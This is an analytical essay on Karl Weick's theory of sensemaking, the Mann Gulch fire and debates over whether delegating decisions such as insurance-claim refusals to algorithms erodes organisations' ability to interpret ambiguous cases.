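# Automation, delegated decisions and the erosion of human sensemaking in organisations

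## What is sensemaking, and how does it differ from making a decision?

Sensemaking is the process by which people turn a confusing situation into one they can put into words and act on. The idea comes from organisation studies, the academic field that studies how firms, agencies and crews hold together and why they sometimes break down. Its main author was Karl Weick (1936–2026) of the University of Michigan, whose 1969 book *The Social Psychology of Organizing* shifted the field's attention from organisations as objects to organising as something people do. The book's central claim, roughly as *On the way to Ithaka* (Tsoukas, Patriotta and colleagues, 2020) puts it, is that events have several possible meanings for people, who become organised by working together to narrow these down.

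Many organisations now use algorithms to decide cases that staff used to decide, such as insurance claims, loan applications and welfare benefits. As well as choosing an outcome, staff had to work out what kind of case they were dealing with, often without noticing that they were doing so. Whether an organisation keeps that ability once a machine chooses the outcomes is an open question, and answering it requires a fairly exact definition of the ability.

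### Seven properties in one office

*Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) defines sensemaking as turning circumstances into a situation that people understand explicitly in words and that "serves as a springboard into action". Weick's late essay *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (2020) describes the process as a loop. People start in a flux of experience, form hunches, put them into words and act on those words, and their action changes the flux they started from.

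Weick (1995) lists seven properties of this process in *Sensemaking in organizations*. An invented example makes them easier to follow. A team leader in a home insurer's claims office sees that water-damage claims from one postcode have doubled in a month.

She spent ten years as a fraud investigator, so a doubling makes her suspect a fraud ring. A colleague who had worked their way up from the customer phone lines would think of families with wet ceilings. Weick's first property of sensemaking is that it starts from identity, meaning that who people take themselves to be shapes what they notice.

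Sensemaking is also retrospective. Each claim looked ordinary on the day it arrived, and they form a cluster only when someone looks back over the month. What she finds depends on what she remembers and which files she happens to open.

A claims handler writes to every claimant in the postcode asking for a plumber's invoice, and four of them withdraw. Her letter caused the withdrawals, which look like a sign of guilt, but perhaps those four had small claims and little patience. Weick calls this property of sensemaking enactment. People change their surroundings by acting, and then interpret surroundings they partly created.

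Sensemaking is also social. She suggests the word "ring" to the colleague from the phone lines, who says the callers sound upset, not rehearsed, and she becomes less sure the word fits. Sensemaking is also ongoing. Claims keep arriving while she thinks, so an interpretation that fitted Monday's claims also has to fit the ones that arrive on Thursday.

Then someone notices that two of the claims name the same plumber. This is a cue, a detail that a person treats as a sign of what is happening. Weick's sixth property is that people build their larger picture from a few such details. A cue means little until somebody interprets it through a frame, the set of categories and expectations they bring to it. Someone who suspects fraud would see the plumber as an accomplice, while someone who thinks a burst water main caused the damage would see him as the only plumber available that week.

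By Friday the office needs an explanation it can act on. The last property of sensemaking is that plausibility drives it more than accuracy does, so "fraud ring" will be enough if it is coherent and colleagues accept it, whether or not it is true. Weick adds that once people have an explanation, later information that contradicts it tends to strengthen their belief in it.

### Where the decision comes in

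Nobody has yet decided what to do about the claims, and the options depend on what the office thinks happened. If it settles on "fraud ring", it can refer the claims to investigators or refuse them outright. If it settles on "burst main", it has to decide how fast to pay and whether to pursue the water company for the money.

In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) describes decision making as starting with clear questions, looking for clear answers and trying to remove ignorance. Sensemaking tries to reduce confusion, and it moves from vague questions to muddy answers and negotiated agreements. He writes that "there is nothing to decide" until people have some idea of what is going on and who they are in it.

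Weick returned to a case that illustrates the difference. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, who wrote a book about the incident, came to think he should ask what the pilots took the helicopters to be, and that it was a mistake to ask why they decided to fire. When he asked the question this way, he was uncomfortable to find that he could imagine making the same error himself.

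An organisation can also build frames of this kind into its vocabulary. Holt and Cornelissen (2014), in *Sensemaking Revisited*, recall the last launch of the space shuttle Columbia, when observers saw a burst of debris at the root of the left wing 82 seconds into the flight. Managers classified the debris as "in-family", NASA's code for a problem that the agency had met before, analysed and understood. Their decision to treat it as largely under control was sound given that label, but the label was wrong.

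### Ambiguity and uncertainty

People can fail to understand a situation in two ways, which need different remedies. One is uncertainty, where they agree on the question but lack information about the answer. If the insurer wants to know what it costs to dry out a flooded kitchen in that postcode, three hundred invoices will give a better answer than three.

Ambiguity is a state in which several readings of a situation are plausible and more data alone does not settle which is right. Thirty more claims from the same street would fit a fraud ring and a burst main equally well. Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, trace the distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity to Weick and the decision theorist James March: people can partly overcome uncertainty by collecting facts, but they can overcome ambiguity only by finding or creating a frame for interpreting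 the facts. Weick's own term was equivocality, which he admitted was awkward but said he chose because to be equivocal is to be open to more than one meaning.

In practice the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. A call to the water company might settle the argument in five minutes by supplying a fact. But someone has to think of a burst main before anyone will make the call, and a team that never considers the possibility can go on collecting claim forms for a year. In a passage that Cappellaro and colleagues quote, Weick describes people in this situation as "not sure what questions to ask".

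### The fire at Mann Gulch

Weick's best-known case is a forest fire, which he studied through Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* (1992) rather than through fieldwork. Maclean drew on archives, visits to the site and interviews with the two crew members then still alive. Weick used the events in the book to examine how organisations break down.

On 5 August 1949, in 97°F (36°C) heat, a small fire was burning on a ridge above Mann Gulch, a steep side valley of the Missouri River in Montana. The US Forest Service sent smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in to reach fires while they are still small. Fifteen had landed by about ten past four. Their radio smashed on the ground when its parachute failed to open. The spotters on the plane expected the crew to have the fire under control by ten the next morning, which made it a "10:00 fire" in the jumpers' slang.

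The men gathered their scattered gear, ate, and joined Jim Harrison, a local guard who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with Harrison and feared that the thick forest could be a "death trap". He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the crew along the far side of the gulch towards the river. Dodge and Harrison then had a quick meal, and at about 5:40 Dodge returned to the head of the line.

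In Weick's account, the crew had by now noticed several cues that did not fit a 10:00 fire. The flames across the gulch looked intense, and the men were growing uneasy. But the foreman had stopped to eat, and one of the jumpers, David Navon, was taking photographs. The others saw the two men behaving as if nothing much was wrong and discounted what they had seen themselves.

Then Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch about 200 yards ahead, between the crew and the river. He turned the men round and led them uphill through dry grass. Most of them had not seen the fire ahead, and knew only that they were now walking away from safety. Rothermel (1993), in *Mann Gulch Fire*, used fire-spread models to reconstruct the next ten minutes for the Forest Service, and he warns that his precise-looking times are estimates. The crew turned at about 5:45 and averaged 170 feet a minute over rough,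 sloping ground on the first leg of the retreat. Once the fire reached the grass, it spread at 170 to 280 feet a minute. At about 5:53 Dodge ordered the men to drop their heavy tools. They sped up to about 360 feet a minute, and the fire, now in thinner timber and stronger wind, sped up to between 360 and 610.

At around 5:55, with the flames perhaps 50 yards behind, Dodge stopped and lit a second fire in the grass in front of him. He meant to clear a patch of ground so that the main fire would have nothing to burn there, and he ordered the men to lie down with him in the ashes. No one did. They saw a foreman setting fire to what looked like the only way out. Hellman appears to have shouted back, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here". Dodge lay down in the burnt patch and survived. Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey escaped through a crevice in the ridge. The other thirteen died, including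 Hellman, who died at noon the next day.

### Roles and meaning collapse together

Weick, following a remark of Freud's about armies, argues that the crew broke up first and the panic followed, though it would be natural to assume that the panic caused the breakup.

Weick picks out two moments. The first was when Dodge put Hellman in front. The crew lost the man whose job was to walk at the rear, repeat the orders and check that everyone had understood them, and its new leader was used to carrying out orders, not plotting escape routes. The gaps between the men widened, and Navon tried to take over as leader. The second moment was the order to drop tools. A firefighter retreating without his tools has reason to wonder what he is, and Weick thinks each man concluded that he was an endangered individual looking after himself. When Dodge, the foreman, then gave the one order that could have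 saved them, the men were no longer a crew, and he sounded to them like a stranger shouting something mad.

Roles and shared understanding normally support each other. Roles help people understand what is happening, since a man who knows his foreman's job can interpret an odd command, and shared understanding keeps people in their roles. Once either weakens, it weakens the other, and the decline continues until people have lost both their grasp of the situation and their means of recovering it. Weick calls this double loss a "cosmology episode". He suggests that a crew could escape this cycle if confusion made its members turn towards one another. They would check who was where and who was in charge, and restoring that structure would restore some meaning.

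Weick's evidence for the role of the group comes mainly from the survivors. Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, and when Rumsey collapsed into a juniper bush, Sallee stood silently beside him until he got up. Dodge kept thinking about the crew even after it no longer existed as a group. But this evidence covers only three men, and there are more ordinary explanations for why they lived. For example, Rothermel records that Sallee and Rumsey had grasped the danger early and moved up close behind Dodge.

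Weick proposes four sources of resilience based on the disaster, but does not test them. The one Dodge displayed was improvisation. He knew that fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, and he knew the Forest Service's rules for emergencies. He combined this knowledge into a response that nobody had taught him. People under pressure usually fall back on their oldest habits, but Weick expects people who work in disorder every day to do so less.

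Another is what he calls a virtual role system, in which each member keeps the whole crew's roles in mind. A jumper who could imagine himself in Dodge's role might have asked why a foreman would light a match.

The attitude of wisdom means acting on what one knows while doubting that it is complete. Weick counts both the overconfident and the overcautious as closed-minded, because the overconfident see no need to be curious and the overcautious are afraid to be. He illustrates the attitude with Naskapi hunters, who hold a caribou's shoulder bone over a fire until it cracks, then hunt in the direction of the cracks. This breaks up habits that the animals would otherwise learn to evade, but a seasoned hunter still has to read the bone. He would lose the randomness if he relied only on his hunches, and the benefit of his experience if he relied only on the cracks. A related idea from studies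 of highly reliable organisations is mindful organising, the shared habit of looking for small failures and resisting simple explanations.

Finally, respectful interaction requires people to trust what others report, to report honestly and to hold on to their own perceptions while doing both. Weick gives the collision of two 747s at Tenerife as a counter-example. When the captain of one began to take off without clearance, his copilot suspected that the other was on the runway ahead but kept quiet.

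### What critics dispute

Some of the objections are factual. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post that checks Weick against Maclean's book, disputes his claim that the crew held a "stubborn belief" in a 10:00 fire. Smokejumpers at that time called every fire they jumped on a ten o'clock fire, so the phrase was not a forecast about this one. After about an hour in the gulch, the men had given up hope of finishing by morning. The terrain also hid the fire from them as it turned deadly, which leaves little for a stubborn belief to explain.

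The testimony supports much of this. Sallee told the official inquiry that when he looked at the fire after landing he "decided it wasn't bad", but this shows only that the crew was relaxed at about five o'clock. The claim that the crew was stubborn is the weakest part of Weick's account. His reading of the escape fire is stronger because it does not depend on what the men had believed an hour before. Rothermel reports that the tools lay within a single 100-foot circle, so the crew was together and obeying Dodge two minutes before it ignored him. This lends some support to Weick's reading because it matches his order of events, but it does not establish his cause, since two minutes of running uphill from a grass fire might scatter any group, however secure its sense of itself.

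Whiteman and Cooper (2011), in *Ecological Sensemaking*, diagnose the same fire differently, stressing the crew's failure to read subtle signs in the landscape. If they are right, the crew's problem was partly a lack of knowledge about grass, slope and wind that better teamwork would not have supplied.

A broader complaint is that sensemaking research explains much in hindsight but predicts little. The website Psych Safety gives this as its main caution in its summary of *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*. The choice of cases makes the problem worse. Weick wrote about Mann Gulch and about the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, where decision makers went on thinking of the plant as "a factory that's stopped". Parrish, Clark and Holloway, in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, examine a 2013 fire that killed 19 firefighters in Arizona. Researchers picked these episodes because people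 died in them. Crews that misjudged a fire just as badly but came home safely go unstudied, so the disasters can't show how often such misjudgements end in deaths. Sandberg and Tsoukas (2015), in *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective*, note that one may doubt whether sensemaking is a theory proper, and Weick himself thought it best to treat it as a set of heuristics.

Schildt, Mantere and Cornelissen (2019) argue in *Power in Sensemaking Processes* that the literature has played down people's interests and goals, and they distinguish two ways power affects sensemaking. Episodic power is a deliberate attempt to influence others. In the insurance office, a director who announces that this is the quarter for catching fraudsters partly settles what the postcode means. Systemic power works through what people take for granted, such as a claims form with a box for suspected fraud but none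 for anything the water company might have done. In 2020, Weick accepted a related criticism, that he had paid too little attention to disagreement over meaning, and gave Hellman's shouted refusal as his example.

Scholars also disagree about where sensemaking happens and how often. Weick lists "social" among its seven properties, yet in his virtual role system one man reconstructs a crew in his own mind. Sandberg and Tsoukas find that the research favoured first cognition and later language, and left out the body and the emotions. Weick calls sensemaking ongoing, but Introna quotes a later formula of his, "Order, interruption, recovery", which makes it sound like something people do when things go wrong. Sandberg and Tsoukas say that one of the field's main limitations is its focus on disruptive episodes, which neglects the quiet interpretation within routine work.

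This disagreement matters for delegation because it affects how much interpreting a firm gives up when it automates its routine claims. The firm gives up very little if people interpret only when something goes wrong, but most of it if they interpret in small amounts all day while handling ordinary files.

### What a loss would look like

A bad outcome is poor evidence that an organisation has lost the ability to make sense of things, because an office can read a situation well and be unlucky, or misread it and still get a good result. One stubborn misreading is not enough evidence either, since on Weick's account people cling to their first explanation with or without machines. Tsoukas and colleagues quote Weick's view that in an equivocal world interpretations are reasonable or unreasonable, and that it makes no sense to call them right or wrong. If one accepts this view, there is no correct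 interpretation against which to judge the office's own.

An observer can, however, record how people handle a case whose meaning is open. The observer could give the claims team an unusual file without the algorithm's score or recommendation, then record whether they remark on details that do not fit, whether they can offer more than one reading and say what would distinguish the readings, and whether they revise their account when a new fact arrives. Schildt and colleagues distinguish committed sensemaking, in which people have settled on an understanding, from provisional sensemaking, in which they keep it open to revision. A team that moved from provisional towards committed sensemaking on files that call for doubt would be showing one symptom of erosion. Sally Maitlis of the University of Oxford, whom Butcher interviewed for the Academy of Management after Weick's death, suggests that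 leaders ask themselves which cues they are ignoring because the cues do not fit their story, and a researcher could count those cues.

A loss is therefore a decline on these measures over time, or a shortfall against a similar organisation where people still make the decisions, on files of equal difficulty. The score has to be removed for the test because people who have stopped interpreting cases when nobody asks them to may still be able to do it, which would mean the ability is unused rather than lost. The comparison is needed because an office that was always bad at interpreting unusual cases did not become so because of its software.

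### Four steps of delegation

How much interpreting is left to people depends partly on the algorithm's role in the decision. Four arrangements, in order of increasing delegation, cover most cases.

| Arrangement | What happens to a doubtful water-damage claim | When a person looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm advises | A fraud score appears beside the file, and a claims handler pays or refuses | Before every outcome |
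| The algorithm decides unless someone vetoes it | A refusal goes out on Friday unless the handler stops it | Before the outcome, if the handler opens the file |
| The algorithm decides, with later checks | The refusal goes out at once, and an auditor reads a sample of files each month | After the outcome, in some cases |
| The algorithm decides alone | The refusal goes out, and no one at the insurer has the task of checking it | Not as a matter of routine |

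The rows from the second down describe delegated decisions, in which an algorithm sets the outcome, or sets it by default. Human review is any check by a person on an algorithm's decisions, before or after they take effect, so the second and third rows both include it, though in very different forms. A single firm may use several of these arrangements at once, for example by paying small claims automatically and sending large ones to staff.

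The scale ranks formal authority, not attention. A handler who accepts every score has the power to decide but never uses it, so her office is on the first row only formally. Timing also affects the evidence available to a reviewer. The handler on the first row can still phone the claimant and hear how she sounds, or send someone to look at the ceiling. The auditor on the third row sees the same claim weeks later as a closed file, after the ceiling has been replastered.

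## What happens to interpretation when an algorithm makes the decision?

Suppose the home insurer builds a system that pays or refuses water-damage claims as they arrive, and an auditor reads a sample of the closed files each month. A retired bus driver in the postcode where claims have doubled finds his kitchen flooded. He submits the web form at nine in the evening and is refused within a minute. Nobody at the insurer has considered what happened in his kitchen. The system sorted his claim using categories of incident that a few people, most of whom had never handled a claim, had chosen some months earlier.

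Interpretation still takes place at this insurer, but other people do it, earlier and once for all claims. *Lifecycle of algorithmic decision making systems* (2021) identifies choices that organisations face when they design, introduce and use these systems. In the bus driver's case, most of the interpretation happened through four design choices: what the system predicts, which categories the form offers, what data the system uses, and how high a score leads to a refusal.

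### Four choices made before the claim arrives

The insurer wants to stop paying dishonest claims. Its old files record how the office handled each claim but not whether it was dishonest, so the data scientists need a proxy, a measurable substitute for dishonesty. Suppose they choose "refused by an investigator or withdrawn by the claimant". That group includes the four people who withdrew when a handler asked for a plumber's invoice. While the team leader was still puzzling over those four, a colleague could question whether withdrawing meant guilt. In the training data, all four count as fraud, and new claimants who resemble them get higher fraud scores.

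*The Optimization Trap*, by Dariusz Jemielniak, retells a case that Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019. A widely used American healthcare algorithm scored patients to determine who would receive additional care, using the past cost of their care as a proxy for need. The algorithm worked as its designers intended, but it systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients because less had historically been spent on their care than on that of equally ill white patients.

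The form offers "burst pipe", "leaking appliance", "storm" and "other". The bus driver picks "burst pipe" because it sounds closest, and as a result his file doesn't mention the water company. Jemielniak's example comes from Virginia Eubanks's work on automated welfare systems in the United States, which denied benefits to people who clearly qualified. A homeless applicant, for instance, might lack the fixed address that the intake algorithm required. A clerk handling a paper form with the same box can write "none" in it and carry on.

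Suppose the model uses the size of the claim, the age of the policy and the number of claims from the same postcode in the past month. Most clusters in the old files came from fraud rings, so a cluster raises the score. When a water main bursts, each honest household that claims therefore makes its neighbours look more suspicious. Staff in the old office could consider a burst main as well as a fraud ring, and the bus driver would probably have mentioned on the phone that the road outside was flooded too. The model has the fraud explanation built in before any claim arrives, and none of its inputs could point to a burst main.

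Lastly, someone has to set the threshold. Let p be the estimated probability that a claim is fraudulent, L the loss from paying a fraudulent claim, and H the harm from refusing an honest one. Refusing is the cheaper choice on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

p > H / (L + H).

If a false payment typically costs £4,000 and the insurer values the harm of refusing an honest customer at £1,000, it should refuse every claim that scores above 0.2. If it values that harm at £16,000, the threshold rises to 0.8. Someone has to decide how bad it is to refuse an honest customer with a flooded kitchen, and that requires a judgement about what an insurer is for. The answer is then stored in the code as a single number that few people will look at again.

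The bus driver's claim scored 0.83. If the model is well calibrated, about 83 in 100 past claims with that score ended in a refusal or a withdrawal. The score measures uncertainty, but the insurer's difficulty with this postcode was ambiguity, since nobody knew whether fraud was the right question to ask. The designers settled that when they chose what to predict, and no score includes the chance that they chose wrongly. This matters for the few claims that have two sensible readings, but hardly at all for a claim like a leaking dishwasher, which has only one.

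Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh (2018), in *Working and Organizing in the Age of the Learning Algorithm*, list four aspects that set learning algorithms apart from earlier technology at work: black-boxed performance, comprehensive digitisation, anticipatory quantification and "hidden politics". The threshold shows how politics can be hidden. A director who wants claims handled more strictly for a quarter can now ask for a lower value of H, whereas before they had to announce a drive against fraudsters, which the claims office could complain about.

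### Weick on screens

Weick coined the term "cosmology episode" in a 1985 essay, "Cosmos vs. Chaos: Sense and Nonsense in Electronic Contexts", which he later reprinted in *Making Sense of the Organization*. He used it to describe the sudden loss of meaning that can follow when an event is "represented electronically in an incomplete, cryptic form". Eight years later, he applied the term to Mann Gulch.

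He gave two reasons for this. The data are flawed because machines collect only some of what a person on the spot would notice, and the people who manage the data can take in only so much. Each problem makes the other worse, because someone who can't make sense of a screen may call up more figures, which have the same gaps and take more effort to absorb.

Weick names five things people do to understand an event and argues that they do less of each at a terminal than away from it. The table applies these activities to the claims office.

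| Activity | Before the system | With only the score and the file on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Effectuating: acting on something to see how it responds | A handler phones the claimant and asks what the street looks like | She can change a field and watch the score move, and learns about the model |
| Triangulating: comparing different kinds of evidence | She sets the invoice against the weather and a neighbour's story | She has several figures, all derived from the same form |
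| Affiliating: comparing views with other people | She tries the word "ring" on a colleague, who doubts it | She and the colleague see the same 0.83 |
| Deliberating: reasoning slowly | She leaves the puzzle until Thursday's claims come in | The next file is waiting |
| Consolidating: putting the event in a context | She connects the claim with roadworks she drove past | The file opens and closes by itself |

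Weick argued from illustrations, and he was writing about the terminals of 1985. Paul (2006), in *Sensemaking in a Distributed Environment*, came closer to a test. He considered how each of Weick's seven properties of sensemaking might suffer when people meet only through technology. For example, the cues might change, and the speed of the machines might leave less time for reflection. He then interviewed 52 health professionals about four projects that linked rural clinics by video to specialists 200 to 400 miles away.

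The rural staff had often been worse off before the video link. One doctor said that in difficult cases "we just took a wild-ass guess", because many patients could not travel and describing a problem by telephone was no substitute for showing it. Another rural doctor used the link to assemble a group of physicians with different expertise to treat drug-resistant infections, and said she would not have taken the problem on without the technology. One of the four projects, for children with leukaemia, had stopped. Participation was voluntary and every project had already run for at least four months, so Paul probably saw the technology at its best. Still, his interviews are hard to reconcile with a general claim that screens destroy meaning. In the clinics someone still sat with the patient and the technology added a colleague to the conversation, whereas the insurer's system removes the conversation.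 Weick's five activities are more useful for checking what a particular system preserves or removes than for judging computers in general.

### When the output becomes the decision

Weick worried that people interpret badly at a screen, but the organisation scholars Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond worry that people will stop seeing any need to interpret. They build their argument in *Insights from "The Machine Stops" to Better Understand Rational Assumptions* (2020) on E. M. Forster's 1909 short story, in which humanity lives underground and a Machine supplies everything. Nobody alive understands the whole of the Machine, and people die when it breaks down.

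1. An organisation can be rational in two ways, which go back to the sociologist Max Weber. Formal rationality is correct calculation by fixed rules. Substantive rationality means asking whether the result serves the values that matter in the case.
2. Algorithms have only formal rationality.
3. When an organisation treats an algorithm's output as its decision, formal rationality takes over the place of substantive rationality. The essay's word for such a decision is "calcucision".
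4. Organisations can't afford this exchange, because data about the past predict the future poorly.
5. Managers who rely too heavily on algorithms lose sight of what the technology was for and where its limits lie. They bring a state of learned helplessness on themselves and end up serving the algorithm.

The last two steps are clearest in *AI can become your next strategic problem*, a summary by Hanken, the Helsinki business school where den Hond works. The fourth step is too broad. Insurance exists because the past predicts some things quite well, such as how many kitchens will flood in an ordinary January. The argument requires only that the past fails to predict unusual months.

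Weber modelled formal rationality on an office full of clerks, so a critic can fairly ask what the algorithm adds. A clerk who applies a rule to a claim for a flooded kitchen can notice that the result is absurd and take the file to someone. An insurer that automates the rule loses that chance, but also avoids the clerk's delays and favouritism. The claim about helpless managers, by contrast, is a prediction about how years of reliance will change people, which a story can illustrate but can't show to be true.

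### Reckoning and judgement

Den Hond and Lindebaum developed the argument further with Christine Moser of VU Amsterdam in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*. They take the word "reckoning" from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who uses it for the kind of calculation that present-day computers can do. Reckoning treats data as facts and its goals and values as given from the start. Their account of judgement comes from the American philosopher John Dewey. A person who judges imagines what each course of action would be like, considers who would be affected, and works out which values are at stake while examining the situation. For example, a handler might start by asking whether the bus driver is lying and come to ask whether her firm owes the street an apology.

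The next premise is that judgement can include reckoning, as when the handler adds up invoices before she makes up her mind, but not the other way round. Anyone who wants to put judgement into an algorithm must therefore first turn it into reckoning, by fixing in advance which values count and by how much. Moser and colleagues call this "ontological assimilation", and think the result is no longer judgement. They conclude that people who come to equate the two will let reckoning replace judgement, and that their morality will grow poorer as a result.

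They describe three ways the two might combine. Algorithms may lead and people follow. People may keep control and use algorithms as tools, which is what most writing on "responsible AI" hopes for. Or each may already be shaping the other. They think the third describes the present, and that organisations which believe they are in full control will drift towards following the algorithms. In their view, attempts to build values into the software don't help, because they too convert judgement into reckoning. One such proposal would have a machine choose at random when both options are wrong. Another would train it on surveys of public preferences, which they think reduces judgement to a popular vote.

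Moser and colleagues draw on the media philosopher Vilém Flusser to explain why people fail to notice the drift. Flusser distinguishes a drawing, which expresses what a person saw, from a technical image, which is a computed arrangement of data that only looks like a drawing. When software classifies a handwritten 8, it processes a grid of pixel intensities, but the person at the screen sees an 8 and assumes that the machine saw one too. Moser and colleagues recommend treating such outputs as models, which may be wrong, instead of as maps. As a warning, they cite drivers who followed their navigation systems into the harbour at Marseille. People can make the same mistake with a fraud score, which appears to describe the bus driver but actually describes old files that resemble his.

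Their own asymmetry allows judgement to include reckoning, so a handler can treat 0.83 as one cue among several and keep judging, and they accept that people may manage this with effort. Whether people do manage it depends on time, training and incentives, so an argument about the nature of judgement can't settle it. Their examples don't settle it either. Fitness trackers that define health as a set of numbers, and children who learn to bark orders at a voice assistant, show technology changing people's habits, but neither shows an organisation losing an ability. Another of their examples is the Dutch government's resignation over an anti-fraud programme in its child benefit scheme. It shows how much harm automated fraud detection can do, but their brief mention doesn't reveal whether officials could no longer interpret a family's file or still could but weren't asked to.

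Moser and colleagues' premise that AI needs categories people have defined beforehand is now dated. They infer it from two kinds of machine learning, one that depends on labelled examples and one that depends on rewards for progress towards a set goal. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and they can take in a claimant's own account of a flooded road without a predefined category for it. This weakens the claim that unusual details can't get into the system, but it doesn't answer Smith's complaint, which Moser and colleagues quote with approval, that nothing matters to a computer.

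### Jemielniak's four mechanisms and the replies to them

Jemielniak makes the case most directly, arguing that AI often makes organisations less rational even as its predictions improve. Aleksandra Przegalinska, his colleague at Kozminski University, replied in the same journal with *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*. She accepts that the four mechanisms he describes are real but disputes the argument he builds on them.

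He starts from a "widespread faith" that AI necessarily produces better decisions. Przegalinska points out that he attributes this faith to no particular person, firm or research programme, and that many of the works he cites were written to attack it. She allows that the phrase may fairly describe vendors' brochures and keen managers. Her objection is sound but weakens his argument only a little, because a bad proxy misleads a sceptical insurer as well as a trusting one, though the sceptic may find out sooner.

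Jemielniak's next premise is that a rational organisation must notice when its categories no longer fit, reframe problems, and ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. He draws on Herbert Simon, who showed that people decide with limited information, time and attention. Przegalinska replies that few human organisations meet this standard. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön found in the 1970s that organisations tend to correct their errors without questioning the norms behind them. Weick's own work shows that people filter out whatever doesn't fit their frame, and Diane Vaughan described the same failing at NASA before the Challenger disaster. Przegalinska adds that Simon spent much of his career building artificial intelligence and hoped it would extend human reasoning.

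This is her strongest point, because showing that something has been lost means comparing algorithms with the people they replaced, and Jemielniak compares real algorithms with ideal people. The crew at Mann Gulch misread the fire without any algorithm. But how errors spread matters as well as how many there are. In the old claims office, the former fraud investigator and the colleague from the phone lines were each prone to misread the postcode, in opposite directions, and their disagreement showed that something was unclear. A single model treats the postcode the same way in every file, so no such disagreement arises. Jemielniak makes a related point when he says that a consistent system can consistently apply a bad rule.

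**Proxy optimisation** is the first mechanism. An organisation turns a vague goal into a measurable target, the algorithm optimises for it efficiently, and the gap between target and goal grows while the figures improve. Jemielniak's main evidence is the healthcare algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. Przegalinska reads that case as an argument for choosing better proxies and auditing them for bias, not as an argument against using algorithms to allocate care. Both readings fit the facts. But choosing a better proxy takes interpretation, because people have to recognise illness without relying on its cost. Her remedy therefore depends on the ability that Jemielniak fears organisations will lose.

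**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. Jemielniak cites experiments on individuals, but his more interesting claim is that in institutions a score becomes a default, and anyone who departs from it has to explain why. A score is also harder to dispute than an opinion because it looks like a measurement. The bus driver could argue with a handler who thought he was lying, but would hardly know how to argue with a score of 0.83. Przegalinska agrees that the bias is well documented, but responds with research on how to design systems in which people and machines work together, including studies of when such teams do better than either alone.

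**Decontextualisation** means that a case loses its particulars when it becomes data. Jemielniak contrasts the algorithm with the officials whom the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, who use discretion, well or badly, in response to the person in front of them. Przegalinska answers that bureaucracies suppressed context with their own categories and standard procedures long before they had algorithms. This is a good reply to the view that human offices are naturally attentive, but a weaker one where staff had real discretion and used it. Whether automation makes decontextualisation worse in a given organisation therefore depends on how its staff handled unusual cases before.

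**Suppressed reflexive judgement** results from the other three. Precise answers lead people to stop asking whether the target is the right one. Besides pointing to human failings, Przegalinska argues here that algorithms can make an organisation more reflective because, unlike a handler's private hunches, they leave a record of decisions that people can examine, compare and challenge.

Przegalinska could well be right about the insurer. A log showing forty refusals in one postcode in a week is a cue that no single handler would have had, and it might prompt someone to ring the water company. But the log holds only what the form collected, so it can show that something odd is happening in the street without showing what. Somebody must also have the job of reading it and know enough about claims to find forty refusals strange. In support, Przegalinska cites Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell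 (2017), who argue that formal systems create new openings for challenge, but an organisation benefits only if it uses those openings.

Przegalinska also objects that Jemielniak generalises from a handful of failures in healthcare, criminal justice and welfare to a thesis about AI and organisations. She replies that every technology and every panel of experts produces failures, and that these show what to fix in particular settings. She adds that the criminal justice evidence is more mixed than he suggests, since Dressel and Farid (2018) found that people with no training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm. She is right about the generalisation. To say "frequently", as Jemielniak does, he would need a count of the organisations where nothing went wrong, and he has none. Sensemaking research has the same weakness when it studies only fatal fires.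 His cases do show that each mechanism can operate, but how often these mechanisms leave an organisation worse at interpretation than its own staff used to be is, as Przegalinska says, an empirical question.

### Two workplaces where interpretation moved

Field studies show what happens to the people who used to interpret, though they can't supply that count either. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends, Faraj and colleagues, 2021) followed the arrival of an algorithmic technology in a sales organisation, where people who disliked the change pretended to go along with it and carried on as before. Jemielniak himself notes, citing Angèle Christin's research on web journalism and criminal justice, that professionals often find ways to limit an algorithm's influence on their work.

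In the sales organisation, the defence failed. When people pretended to comply, they made it easier for others to champion the technology for show, and that advocacy encouraged more pretence. The organisation eventually adopted in full the change that the pretence was meant to prevent. The same could happen at the insurer, where a handler who ticks "score consulted" on every file and then phones the claimant anyway would produce the usage figures that justify cutting the phone calls.

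Pachidi and colleagues describe what changed as a "regime of knowing", meaning a shared sense of what is worth knowing, which actions produce that knowledge and who has the authority to decide. According to a summary by VU Amsterdam, the sales organisation went from relying on a deep understanding of customers, built through personal contact and strong relationships, to relying on predictions that a model drew from large datasets. The change therefore affected what counted as evidence as well as where decisions were made. A salesperson's lunch with a customer, previously a way of gathering evidence, might now look like time away from work.

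*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on 31 months of observing how the Dutch police introduced a learning algorithm that predicted where and when crime would occur. Intelligence officers had to translate its output for police managers. At first they just passed the predictions on, but later they began to explain them, and later still to select among them. The officers could not see how the model arrived at a prediction, so they could not translate its reasoning and eventually replaced it with their own judgements.

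The police had formally handed part of their interpretation to a machine, but in practice a small group of staff gained more say than before over what crime in the district meant. The managers they advised could not easily tell which parts of the advice came from the model. This counts against the expectation that algorithms drive out judgement, but it offers little reassurance to those who reject that expectation, because the staff's judgement now carried the authority of a prediction and was harder to question.

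### When is the move a loss?

Moving interpretation from one group to another can improve it. The insurer's data scientists can compare a hundred thousand files at once, and may find that one plumber's name appears in claims from three distant cities, a pattern no handler could spot from her own files. They also have time to debate what should count as fraud, which a handler with thirty files to clear does not. If they define it well, the bus driver and many other claimants benefit.

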